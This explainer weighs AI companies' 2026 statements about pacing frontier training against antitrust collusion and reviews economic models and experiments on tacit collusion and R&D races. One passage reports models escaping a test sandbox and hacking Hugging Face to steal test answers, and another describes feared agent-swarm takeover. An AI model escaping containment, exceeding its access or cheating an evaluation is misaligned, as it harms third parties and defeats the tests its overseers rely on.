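# Tacit collusion or safety coordination? How to judge AI companies' promises to slow frontier training

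## What did the AI companies say about slowing down, and why was it called collusion?

Frontier training means building AI models more capable than any that exist. A company uses tens of thousands of specialized chips to adjust the internal numbers of a very large neural network until the network predicts text and code well. It then trains the network further on tasks with checkable answers, such as fixing a software bug. A frontier developer is a company that does this at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. In the United States, the main ones are Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini, from its laboratory Google DeepMind) and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (Grok). Meta also trains large models, and Chinese developers, which offer models that anyone can download, are closing the gap.

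Between June and September 2026, leaders at all four companies said publicly that this work should slow down, or at least that the world should be able to slow it. By mid-September, some of their customers were calling that collusion.

The collusion charge is worth taking seriously because frontier AI is an oligopoly, a market with so few sellers that each one's best choice depends on what the others do. OpenAI, for example, cannot plan a release without considering Anthropic's. In this market, speed may matter more than price. A developer that slows down while its rivals press on risks losing customers, staff and investors, but it risks much less if they slow down too. Any developer that talks seriously about slowing down therefore ends up talking about its competitors.

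Pacing means deliberately slowing improvement in model capabilities without stopping it, while a pause is a temporary stop. Headlines used the two terms interchangeably all summer.

### June and July: asking for the option

On 4 June Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published *When AI builds itself*. Their evidence came largely from inside the company. In May Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark acknowledged that counting lines almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. They thought the trend pointed toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors, and that this could raise the risk of people losing control of the resulting systems.

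Favaro and Clark wrote that if systems existed to let developers check on one another, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. The statement has two conditions, and "expect" is weaker than a promise. They explained that they set the conditions because a lab that pauses alone changes who the front-runner is and achieves little else. A joint pause invites cheating, since training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and a lab that secretly continued could take the lead. Favaro and Clark asked for the ability to hold an industrywide pause, though Fortune (2026) reported the essay as a call for the pause itself.

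OpenAI took a similar position within days. On 8 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that an international organization should make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". In July Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for an AI standards body (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*).

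The subject became less abstract on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. On 28 July, employees of several frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that eventually drew 1,386 signatures. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", that every company and country faces strong pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to control the pace of the whole frontier. Their one request was for the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. As Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they did not ask any company to slow down at that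 point.

Individuals signed the letter, but Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it as companies. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as well as Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces both companies' endorsements and an early count of 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google. Musk's company was absent. Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. One company had therefore helped draft a text on slowing down that a rival had endorsed. Mowshowitz quotes one signatory, Geoff Penington of OpenAI, as saying that coordinating a slowdown "comes with a host of eg antitrust issues".

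### September: from an option to a plan

State lawmakers also pressed the companies to deal with each other directly. In a letter of 3 September, which the New York State Assembly (2026) published, they called on all frontier laboratories to set up a pacing framework at once, "jointly negotiated and independently verifiable by third parties". They expected government to move too slowly and did not want the laboratories to wait for it. A few days later Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The federal government opposed a pause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, saying that week, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

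On 9 September, OpenAI's head of global affairs set out the company's position in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Lehane asked Congress for mandatory safety rules and proposed that frontier labs write standards together in the meantime, "building a voluntary effort now, with or without government support". These would include standards on when development should slow or stop. The piece appeared three days before the essay that most accounts treat as the start of the affair.

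In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that the industry must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He said two things had changed his mind over the preceding months. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next AI. Second, the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned than the one in that incident, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the danger. He also thought slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too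 weak to learn much from.

Amodei's plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
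3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, so far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the evaluators immediately and unilaterally. The limits on speed come in the second step, which requires rivals to take part, and some of that coordination would also need the government's help because of competition law. He asked Washington to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), an Associated Press story. The government would not have to join the talks. He also insisted that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

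### Who replied, and when

Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly agreed the same day. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," Altman wrote, adding that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same kind of access. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." The Associated Press story in Fortune dates the essay and all three replies to Saturday 12 September. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) places Altman's reply a day after the essay, but that cannot be right, since the article was published on the 12th and says the essay came out on Saturday.

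Altman's best-known sentence came later. He wrote that OpenAI did not "need to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work. The Associated Press quotes this without a date, right after Amodei's request for a waiver, so a reader could easily take it for part of Saturday's exchange. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, dates it to 14 September, two days after the essay, and this is the better date because Stan gives the order of events explicitly. On the 12th, Altman endorsed a goal and matched one measure, but he did not address the legal obstacle Amodei had raised until the 14th.

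Altman's sentence ends with "to begin the work of providing this confidence", and it comes after he welcomes a federal framework of consistent safety requirements. He may have meant only assuring people that the models are safe, which companies can do without agreeing on how fast to train them. He could also have been accepting Amodei's second step and declining to ask permission. On 15 September, Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. If "several weeks" is accurate, that work began before the essay, and the public exchange of 12 September was not the companies' first contact.

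The table separates the statements by how firmly they bound anyone.

| Date (2026) | Speaker | Proposed | Committed to alone | Made conditional on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Favaro and Clark, Anthropic | Means of verifying a slowdown or pause | Research and meetings toward those means | Slowing or pausing, if other frontier developers verifiably do so |
| 28 July | Employees of several developers | US support for international pacing tools | Nothing | Any later slowdown, which the tools would make possible |
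| 9 September | Lehane, OpenAI | Federal rules; common standards on when to slow or stop | Slowing or stopping systems that OpenAI cannot sufficiently safeguard | The common standards |
| 12 September | Amodei, Anthropic | Evaluators, then limits on speed, then a global arrangement | Evaluators inside Anthropic | Limits on speed, which need rivals and some government support |
| 12 September | Altman, OpenAI | Pacing, in general terms | Evaluators inside OpenAI | No stated condition |
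| 12 September | Musk, SpaceXAI | Agreement with Amodei | Nothing | Nothing |

Hassabis's agreement on the 12th, which followed his July proposal for a standards body, also belongs with these. In the other rows, the companies' unconditional commitments were mostly to inspection and research. They made slower training depend on what rivals did, except that Lehane said OpenAI would slow or stop on its own when it could not make a system safe enough. OpenAI judges when that point has come, so an outsider would struggle to hold it to the promise.

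### Why people called it collusion

Four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, accusing them of agreeing to improve their models more slowly. Their filing, as quoted by Stan, describes a deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Competition between AI companies benefits customers mainly through better models. Subscribers get a more capable product for the same monthly price because each company fears what its rivals will release. The customers complain that if the companies agree to slow down, subscribers will pay the same price for a less capable product than competition would have given them.

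Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, objected to the waiver in particular. They called the companies' wish for an antitrust exemption a ruse, although they too wanted safety talks to go ahead and set out how to structure them. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and claimed that efforts to limit the technology were part of a "conspiracy". He used the word loosely, but it helped establish the idea that the companies were colluding.

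The AI companies' openness is weaker evidence against collusion than it seems. Price-fixers do not usually publish their plan, ask the government for a waiver and offer desks to outside inspectors. But a chief executive's public essay also reaches three competitors, who can reply with essays of their own without meeting.

### Four explanations

The statements fit at least four accounts of what the companies were doing.

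One possible explanation is collusion for profit. The companies would want to compete less hard because a slower race would earn them more jointly, perhaps by letting them spend less on each new generation of models, and they would cite safety because it sounds more respectable than profit. They might have reached an actual agreement, or each might hold back because it expects the others to.

The companies describe slowing down as safety coordination. In safety coordination, rivals adjust their conduct together to lower a risk of harm, and would do so even if it did not raise their joint profit. A slowdown that turned out to be profitable would still qualify if the companies would have gone through with it at a loss.

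Another possibility is that the companies did not coordinate and each spoke for its own benefit. Sounding responsible can help a company with recruitment, regulators and investors, even if it never slows down. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed to reports that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public only days before the June essay. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, said that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and cited OpenAI's efforts against mandatory audits in several states.

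The last explanation is that the motives are mixed. A frightened chief executive may also notice that a joint slowdown would protect the company's position. Anthropic and SpaceXAI may have different reasons for saying the same thing. Researchers may sign a statement out of alarm while the finance department likes it for other reasons. Robert O'Callahan, who signed the July statement, responded to the charge of hidden motives in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), writing that everyone he knew among the signatories was sincere. There is no particular reason to doubt him, but the staff's sincerity does not show why a company endorsed the statement or what it will do when slowing down gets expensive.

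We can't tell the companies' motives from their wording either, because people acting on any of the four motives could have written it. One example is the June statement that Anthropic would expect to slow if others verifiably did. A developer that feared its own technology would say this, since slowing alone might only hand the lead to someone less careful. A would-be cartel member would also say it, since holding back is profitable only when rivals do the same. A company with no intention of slowing could say it safely, knowing that nobody had built a way to verify a slowdown. Amodei's argument that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage" is also ambiguous, because he may have been removing the main obstacle to caution or describing the purpose of a cartel.

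Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. Musk's three words are a clear example. The offer to admit evaluators is more than cheap talk, at least once they are inside, because they could publish something that badly embarrasses the company. Constantin reports that Anthropic's version gives them badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. This is some evidence of good faith, and it makes it hard to believe that the companies were only talking. It is weaker evidence against collusion, because companies that had agreed to hold each other back would also want someone reliable to check that nobody was cheating.

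## How can rivals restrain competition without agreeing to?

Rivals who jointly restrain competition have to monitor one another, because each would earn more by secretly competing harder. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, made this problem central to the economics of collusion. He assumed that a handful of sellers would like to act as a single monopolist, since that maximizes their combined profit, and argued that the difficulty lies in policing the arrangement. A seller who secretly undercuts the agreed price wins customers from the others, so the arrangement lasts only if the others are likely to notice.

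Stigler wrote mainly about explicit collusion, in which rivals communicate and agree to restrain competition. But rivals who have never spoken can also watch each other. In tacit collusion, they compete less than they otherwise would, without an agreement, because each expects the others to retaliate if it competes harder. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, point out that this "need involve no communication between the parties". Economists call it collusion only because customers may end up paying what a cartel would have charged.

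### The basic calculation

Economists study this as a repeated game, in which the same firms face the same choice repeatedly and can respond to what happened before. Suppose n firms sell an identical product at the same cost, and customers all buy from the cheapest seller. If the firms compete normally, the price falls to cost and they earn only the ordinary return. If they all charge some higher price, they share a profit of π in each period.

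Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, showed that firms can sustain this restraint without a binding contract by following a simple rule. Each firm holds back as long as all the others have. If any firm defects by selling more than the shared restraint allows, they all compete normally forever. Friedman's firms choose quantities, but the version with prices is easier to follow.

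Whether the rule works depends on the discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a company values next period's profit relative to this period's. At d = 0.9, a dollar next period is worth 90 cents now. A firm that sticks to the high price earns π/n in every period, which is worth

π/n × (1 + d + d² + …) = π / [n(1 − d)].

A firm that shaves its price by a cent takes the whole market, and all of π, for one period. After that it earns nothing. Sticking to the high price is therefore at least as good as cheating when

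π / [n(1 − d)] ≥ π, which simplifies to **d ≥ 1 − 1/n**.

Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5, three need 0.67 and four need 0.75. Each extra firm makes restraint harder, because each firm's share of the collusive profit shrinks while the amount it can take from the others by cheating grows. The size of π doesn't affect these thresholds, since a more profitable market raises the gain from cheating and the eventual loss in the same proportion.

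The threat also has to be believable. This one is, because once every firm expects the price to equal cost, none can do better by raising its own price. Firms can punish more harshly, for instance by selling below the normal competitive price for a while. In one European case, Compagnie Maritime Belge, shipping companies were accused of chartering "fighting ships" to sail head to head against a particular competitor. Such tactics cost the punishing firms money too, so they need a long-run reason to carry them out.

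A threshold of 0.75 is fairly easy to meet. Four firms can collude at any interest rate up to 33% per period, and if a period is a month, almost every solvent company faces a rate below that. Taken literally, the formula would make collusion possible in nearly every market with a few sellers. But it leaves out most of what makes collusion hard in practice. For example, it assumes that rivals discover cheating immediately and that the market lasts forever.

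### Slow detection, short-lived markets and growth

Suppose a defection goes unnoticed for T periods and brings in the whole market throughout. The cheat now earns π × (1 + d + … + d^(T−1)), or π(1 − d^T)/(1 − d), before the punishment starts. Comparing that with the value of sticking to the high price gives

**d^T ≥ 1 − 1/n**.

Ivaldi and colleagues derive this for two firms that can change their prices only every T periods, and the algebra is the same for n firms that are slow to notice cheating. The left-hand side is today's value of a dollar that arrives when the punishment begins. With four firms, it must be at least 75 cents, so if T = 4, d must be at least 0.93. A company that discounts the future at 10% a year would just meet the condition if cheating took three years to surface, but not if it took four.

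Now suppose the market has probability h of ending each period. A firm then collects next period's profit only with probability 1 − h, so d(1 − h) replaces d. For four firms and h = 0.2, the threshold for d rises from 0.75 to about 0.94. Above h = 0.25, four firms could not collude even if they valued the future as much as the present. Ivaldi and colleagues derive the same formula for a market where an outside inventor may drive out the existing sellers, and for one where either of two sellers may make a breakthrough that drives out the other.

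Market growth, by contrast, makes collusion easier to sustain because it raises future profits. If the market grows at rate g, d(1 + g) replaces d, so growth of 10% per period lowers the four-firm threshold to 0.68. But this holds only while the number of firms stays the same, and growing markets tend to attract new ones. That is probably why competition authorities have often treated growth as an obstacle to collusion.

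The table gives the lowest discount factor at which firms can sustain the high price, changing one assumption at a time.

| Number of firms | Basic case | Cheating unnoticed for 4 periods | 20% chance per period that the market ends | 10% growth per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.97 | Impossible | 0.80 |

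The obstacles also compound. With four firms, a four-period delay and a 20% chance each period that the market ends, collusion requires d(1 − h) to be at least 0.93, but it can't exceed 0.8 however patient the firms are. Patient enough firms could still collude if they faced only the delay or only the risk of the market ending. With both, the market would have to grow by at least 16% per period to make collusion possible.

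These numbers depend on the assumption that a firm that cheats captures the whole market. If customers are slow to switch, cheating brings in less, so firms need less patience to resist it, although a price war is also a weaker punishment. The formulas are more useful for seeing how each factor affects collusion than for deciding whether firms in a real industry can sustain it.

### When rivals can't see what the others are doing

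Stigler calculated how likely rivals are to detect secret discounts. If a rival has a 1% chance of hearing about any one discount, a seller who offers it to 100 customers has a 63% chance of exposure, and one who offers it to 1,000 is almost certain to be exposed. He concluded that collusion should hold up better against small buyers than against large ones, which can get a private deal. It should also work well against governments that open sealed bids in public, because the other sellers can see exactly who cut the price.

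More often, a firm sees only that it has lost some customers and has to decide whether a rival is cheating or it has been unlucky. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to playing dice with someone who may have loaded them. If you would lose about 15 rounds in 50 with fair dice, losing 20 isn't very suspicious, because bad luck alone would cause that about one time in twelve. Losing 40 in 100 is the same proportion, but bad luck would cause it only about one time in fifty. Losing 400 in 1,000 would leave no real doubt that the dice were loaded.

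Having many buyers helps colluding firms for the same reason. Stigler considered four sellers whose customers normally return to the same supplier 90% of the time. If there are 20 buyers in the market, a secret price-cutter can take extra business from each rival worth about 15% of a typical seller's sales before the rival becomes suspicious. With 400 buyers, the figure is under 3%. His threshold for suspicion is arbitrary, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. Secret price cuts are easy to hide when there are few buyers and they switch suppliers often.

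*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models colluding firms that can't be sure whether a rival has cheated. Each firm chooses how much to produce and sees the market price, which falls when a rival overproduces but also when demand is weak. The firms therefore use a trigger price. They all restrict output while the price stays above it. When the price falls below it, they compete normally for a fixed time, then restrict output again. A firm that considers producing a little extra must weigh the added profit against a higher risk of setting off a price war.

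In the model, no firm ever cheats and every firm knows this, but price wars still happen whenever demand is weak enough. If the firms ignored a low price because they trusted each other, cheating would become profitable and the trust would be misplaced. So repeated price wars may be part of how a successful cartel works, though people had usually taken them as a sign that a cartel kept falling apart.

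Ivaldi and colleagues give a simplified version with two firms, in which demand falls to zero in some periods. Even with the longest possible price wars, the firms need a discount factor of at least 1/[2(1 − m)], where m is the probability of a period without demand. At m = 0.2 that is 0.63, and above m = 0.5 collusion is impossible. The firms would choose price wars just long enough to deter cheating, since they know periods without demand will start some of them even if neither firm cheats.

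Green and Porter limited their model to stable industries where firms compete only on quantity, share knowledge of everything except rivals' output, and have a signal that is informative but unreliable. They thought American rail freight in the 1880s fit quite well. In a worked example with numbers close to Porter's estimates for the railroads, a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks. They wrote that it was logically possible for firms to arrive at such an elaborate scheme tacitly, but more natural to assume an explicit agreement.

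Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, modeled colluding firms that can all see the state of demand. The temptation to cheat is greatest in a boom, because a cheat captures an unusually large market now and is punished later, when demand is average. Their earlier working paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), shows that sensible colluders lower their price in good times until cheating no longer pays, giving up some profit to keep the arrangement intact. An outsider might call that a price war, even though no firm has defected or is being punished.

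If two firms face demand that is equally likely to be 50% above or below normal in each period, the minimum discount factor at which they can always charge the full monopoly price rises from 0.5 to 0.6. A predictable cycle makes collusion even harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats at the peak knows much of its punishment will come in the slump, when it has less profit to lose.

The evidence for either account is thin. Rotemberg and Saloner cite cement, cars in the 1950s, and the railroads of the 1880s, an industry Green and Porter also use. If both theories of price wars fit the railroads, the price record alone is weak evidence of why prices fell. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a study of manufacturing industries, found little sign of price wars in either recessions or booms. It did find that prices in high-margin industries tended to move against the business cycle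 more than prices elsewhere, as Rotemberg and Saloner would expect.

### Which markets make it easier

Ivaldi and colleagues examined how each feature of a market changes the gain from cheating and the cost of being punished.

| Feature of the market | Effect on collusion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Few competitors | Helps | Each firm has more to protect and less to steal, and a small group finds a common understanding more easily |
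| Similar market shares | Helps, mostly as a symptom | Unequal shares usually reflect unequal costs or quality, which do the real damage |
| Barriers to entry | Necessary | Newcomers compete the profit away, and a firm that expects them anyway has little to lose from punishment |
| Frequent sales and price changes | Helps | Retaliation comes sooner |
| Transparency | Helps | Firms can tell cheating from bad luck, especially with prompt figures for each company |
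| Growing demand | Helps if nobody enters | There is more future profit to lose |
| Fluctuating demand | Hinders | Cheating is especially tempting at a peak |
| Frequent innovation | Hinders collusion on price | A breakthrough can put one firm beyond its rivals' reach, or sweep them all away |
| Unequal costs | Hinders | The low-cost firm wants a lower price and has less to fear from a price war |
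| Unequal production capacity | Hinders | The larger firm can grab more customers, and smaller ones can't do much to punish it |
| Unequal quality | Hinders | A better product gives its seller the same advantages as lower costs |
| Products for different tastes | Unclear | A price cut wins fewer customers, but a price war also does less harm |
| Contact in several markets | Helps | Firms meet more often and can punish in one market what a rival did in another |
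| Powerful buyers | Hinders | They can bunch their orders, which makes cheating more rewarding and retaliation slower |
| Shared ownership, joint ventures and cooperation agreements | Helps | Hurting a part-owned rival costs the owner money, and a firm can punish a partner by contributing less |
| A maverick firm | Hinders | A firm with unusual costs or a short horizon may refuse any terms the others could live with |
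| Strong network effects | Hinders | One round of undercutting can tip the market for good, leaving rivals unable to respond |

Buyers can sometimes change these conditions on purpose. The US government bought vaccines in bulk so that each auction was worth more and the next one was further away. In the basic model, customers' sensitivity to price doesn't affect whether firms can sustain collusion, but when customers have few alternatives, collusion is more profitable and hurts them more.

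Several of the entries interact, so a checklist that scores each market separately can miss collusion. Suppose two firms have one market to themselves and share a second with a third company. Collusion in the second market alone would require a discount factor of 0.67. The two firms can collude in both markets at 0.6 if they give the third company a larger share of the second and use the first to discipline each other.

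Firms can also limit capacity, building fewer factories so that scarcity raises the price later. This is harder to police because investments are infrequent and difficult to undo, so once a defector has built a factory, its rivals have to accept it. Ivaldi and colleagues report work by Kai-Uwe Kühn showing that this makes collusion impossible when demand is constant and capacity never wears out. If demand grows or equipment ages quickly, firms have to keep building, which gives rivals new chances to retaliate.

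In *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, Davies, Olczak and Coles (2007) used the European Commission's merger decisions to infer when it believed tacit collusion was likely. They found that the Commission treated it as rare and largely confined to markets with two firms of similar size.

### The theory allows collusion without predicting it

A market can have every feature that favours tacit collusion and still be competitive. In the repeated game, pricing at cost in every period is always an equilibrium, because a firm that expects its rivals to do so cannot gain by charging a different price. In the basic model, firms patient enough to sustain the monopoly price can also sustain any price between that and cost.

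Fudenberg and Maskin proved a much more general result in 1986, known as a folk theorem because game theorists had believed versions of it long before anyone published a proof. Roughly, if players are patient enough, almost any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if each player does better than the worst the others could force on it. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that the theory cannot predict which of these outcomes an industry will reach. Four firms with a discount factor above 0.75 could therefore be colluding, but their discount factor is not evidence that they are.

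Watching the market may not show whether rivals are colluding either. Green and Porter objected that in Friedman's model, the threat of punishment works so perfectly that no firm ever carries it out. An investigator would then see a steady price and no punishments.

Having so many possible outcomes is also a problem for the firms, because they have to settle on the same one. Without talking, they may not even know what restraint requires. Ivaldi and colleagues ask whether "not upsetting your competitors" would mean only avoiding price cuts or also avoiding improvements in quality, and whether a Christmas promotion would violate the spirit of the understanding. Such an understanding could be easy to enforce once it exists but almost impossible to reach without communicating.

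So talking is useful to rivals even when nobody can enforce their promises. The formulas above can't show how much difference it makes, because the incentive to cheat is the same whether or not the firms have talked. Economists have used experiments to measure it instead.

### Collusion in the laboratory

Field data on cartels come from firms that decided to form one and then got caught. In a laboratory, researchers can decide who talks and observe the groups that fail to collude.

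In 2004 Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler reported experiments in which participants chose how much to produce in markets of two to five firms. Pairs often managed some restraint and groups of four rarely did, a result they summed up as "two are few and four are many". Later work mostly agrees. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists several studies that found more collusion in smaller groups, though in one of them the difference between two and three firms was not statistically significant when the participants were managers.

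*Explicit vs. tacit collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) tested how communication between firms affects pricing. The experiment put 168 students in markets of two, four, six or eight firms, with six markets of each size in the main comparison. In each period, every participant picked a whole-number price from 0 to 100. Production cost nothing, and the firm with the lowest price sold to all 300 simulated customers, with tied firms splitting the profit. Each group played at least 20 periods without communicating, then at least 20 more in which they could type messages to each other for a minute before setting prices, though they could not enforce any promises. After the twentieth period of each phase, there was a 5/6 chance of going on to another period.

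| Number of firms | Average selling price without talk | Average selling price with talk | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43.1 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 62.5 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54.1 |

Prices rose with communication in all 24 markets. Four-firm groups gained the most, since pairs already colluded fairly well without talking and larger groups had trouble sustaining collusion even when they could talk. Results varied a lot around the averages, particularly among groups of six, and once a price had fallen, participants seldom got it back to the highest level.

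The patience formula also predicts little by itself, and whether firms could talk explained much more about who colluded. Fonseca and Normann suggest using the 5/6 chance of continuing, about 0.83, as the discount factor. By that measure, four firms exceed the 0.75 they need to sustain collusion, but they barely colluded when they couldn't talk. Eight firms fall short of the 0.875 they need, yet they kept the price above half the maximum when they could chat for a minute.

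Communication also affected prices after it ended. In another set of four-firm markets, participants could talk in the first phase but not in the second. The average price was 89.0 while they could talk and 67.0 afterward, compared with 6.0 for four-firm groups that had not yet talked. Practice doesn't explain this, because groups that never communicated averaged only 2.8 in the first phase and 5.7 in the second. With just six markets in each arrangement, the difference between 67.0 and 6.0 falls just short of significance at the 5% level (p = 0.055), but it is large. It suggests that firms colluding without communication may be doing so because they talked in the past.

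The participants were students playing for about £14 each in a market where the cheapest seller takes everything, so the figures don't transfer to real companies. Real firms also choose whether to talk. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, ran a similar comparison in which firms chose quantities instead of prices. Their findings complicate efforts to screen industries for cartels. Where conditions are ideal for collusion, firms may earn high profits without the risk of talking, so illegal cartels may be more common where silent collusion is possible but doesn't work very well.

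The kind of communication matters too. Fonseca and Normann note that in earlier experiments, one-sided messages such as a single firm's price announcement usually lost their effect over time, while open discussion among all the firms kept prices up. *Communication and Market Sharing* (Freitag, Roux and Thoni, 2020) compared hard information, which other firms can check, with soft information, which they must trust. Hard information raised prices only slightly, while soft information raised them substantially. This fits better with the idea that firms mostly need help settling on what to do than with the idea that their main difficulty is detecting cheats. None of these experiments tested a public essay that rivals answer within hours, which falls somewhere between an announcement and a discussion.

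## Can companies collude on the speed of innovation?

Most of the theory of collusion concerns prices and output, but the AI companies' customers accuse them of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Rivals can want such an agreement even if they never discuss prices, because part of what a company earns from an improvement comes from sales it takes from competitors. When all the companies improve together, those gains cancel out, but each company still has to pay for its research.

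### Why racing can cost more than it earns

Suppose two firms evenly split a yearly profit of $100 million. Each can spend $20 million on an upgrade, and an upgrade by either or both would raise the market's total profit to $110 million. If only one firm upgrades, it gets $80 million, or $60 million after paying for the upgrade, and its rival gets $30 million. If both upgrade, each gets $55 million, or $35 million after paying for the upgrade.

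Upgrading is the better choice whatever the rival does. A company makes $60 million instead of $50 million if its rival doesn't upgrade, and $35 million instead of $30 million if it does. So both upgrade, and each ends up $15 million poorer than if neither had. Both would gladly agree not to upgrade, but their customers would object, because without the race they wouldn't get the better product.

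Kenneth Arrow gave another reason in 1962. An established seller gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because some of the new profit replaces profit it already earns. Economists call this the replacement effect. If a monopolist earns $400 million a year and a cheaper process would let it earn $1.6 billion, the process is worth $1.2 billion a year to the monopolist. The process is worth the full $1.6 billion to a newcomer that could use it to drive the monopolist out. Rivals who plan their research together have incentives more like the monopolist's, since one member's gain at another's expense adds nothing to the group's profit.

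The effect disappears in this example if an outsider might develop the process first. The monopolist could then lose its $400 million by waiting, so the process is worth $1.6 billion to it too. Established firms can therefore sustain a joint slowdown only to the extent that they are protected from outside competitors.

Glenn Loury in 1979, and Tom Lee and Louis Wilde in 1980, modeled races in which the first to finish takes the whole prize. Each firm works faster to improve its own chance of winning and ignores the fact that this lowers everyone else's. Here is a small version of Lee and Wilde's race. Four firms chase a discovery worth $100 million to whoever makes it first. Each picks a speed x, the number of such discoveries it would expect to make per year, and pays running costs of $50 million × x² a year until somebody wins. If X is the four speeds added together and money loses 10%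 of its value per year of delay, a firm's expected profit in millions is

(100x − 50x²) / (0.1 + X).

| | Each firm chooses alone | The four choose together |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each firm | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| Running costs per firm, per year | $37 million | $2 million |
| Average wait for the discovery | 3.5 months | 15 months |
| Combined expected profit | $55 million | $80 million |

When the firms coordinate, they earn almost 50% more, and everyone else waits about a year longer for the innovation. The model leaves out a lot, including the possibility of one firm getting ahead, because a firm's chance of success depends only on its current spending. In models where firms can see who is leading, a clear lead may discourage the others, slowing the race without any agreement.

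Economists say that firms in these races overspend. The four firms certainly do in the sense that they spend more than is good for them jointly, but whether they spend more than is good for society depends on how much of the discovery's value the winner doesn't collect. With these numbers, the racing speed would be about right for society if the discovery were worth $1.6 billion to everyone together, sixteen times the prize. The slower speed would be right only if the prize were the discovery's entire value. So the patent-race result explains why companies might want a truce, but it doesn't show that anyone else should want one.

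### When joint decisions mean more research

Cooperation doesn't always reduce research. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) models two firms that first choose how much to spend on cutting their production costs and then choose how much to produce. Some of each firm's findings leak to its rival, so research that cuts one firm's unit cost by $1 also cuts the rival's by β dollars, where β lies between 0 (perfect secrecy) and 1 (the rival learns everything).

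Let m be the gap between the most any customer would pay and the unit cost before research, b the rate at which the price falls as output rises, and x₁ and x₂ the two firms' own cost reductions. Before it pays for research, the first firm's profit works out as

[m + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂]² / 9b.

The last term in the brackets explains the whole result. When β is below one half, 2β − 1 is negative and the rival's research hurts the first firm. Two firms deciding together take that damage into account and cut back. Above one half, each firm's research does the other a favor that it would ignore if it were deciding alone, so deciding together raises the effort of both. If γ measures how quickly research gets expensive, each firm's cost reduction is

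- m(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)] when they decide separately, and
- m(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²] when they decide on research together but still compete in selling.

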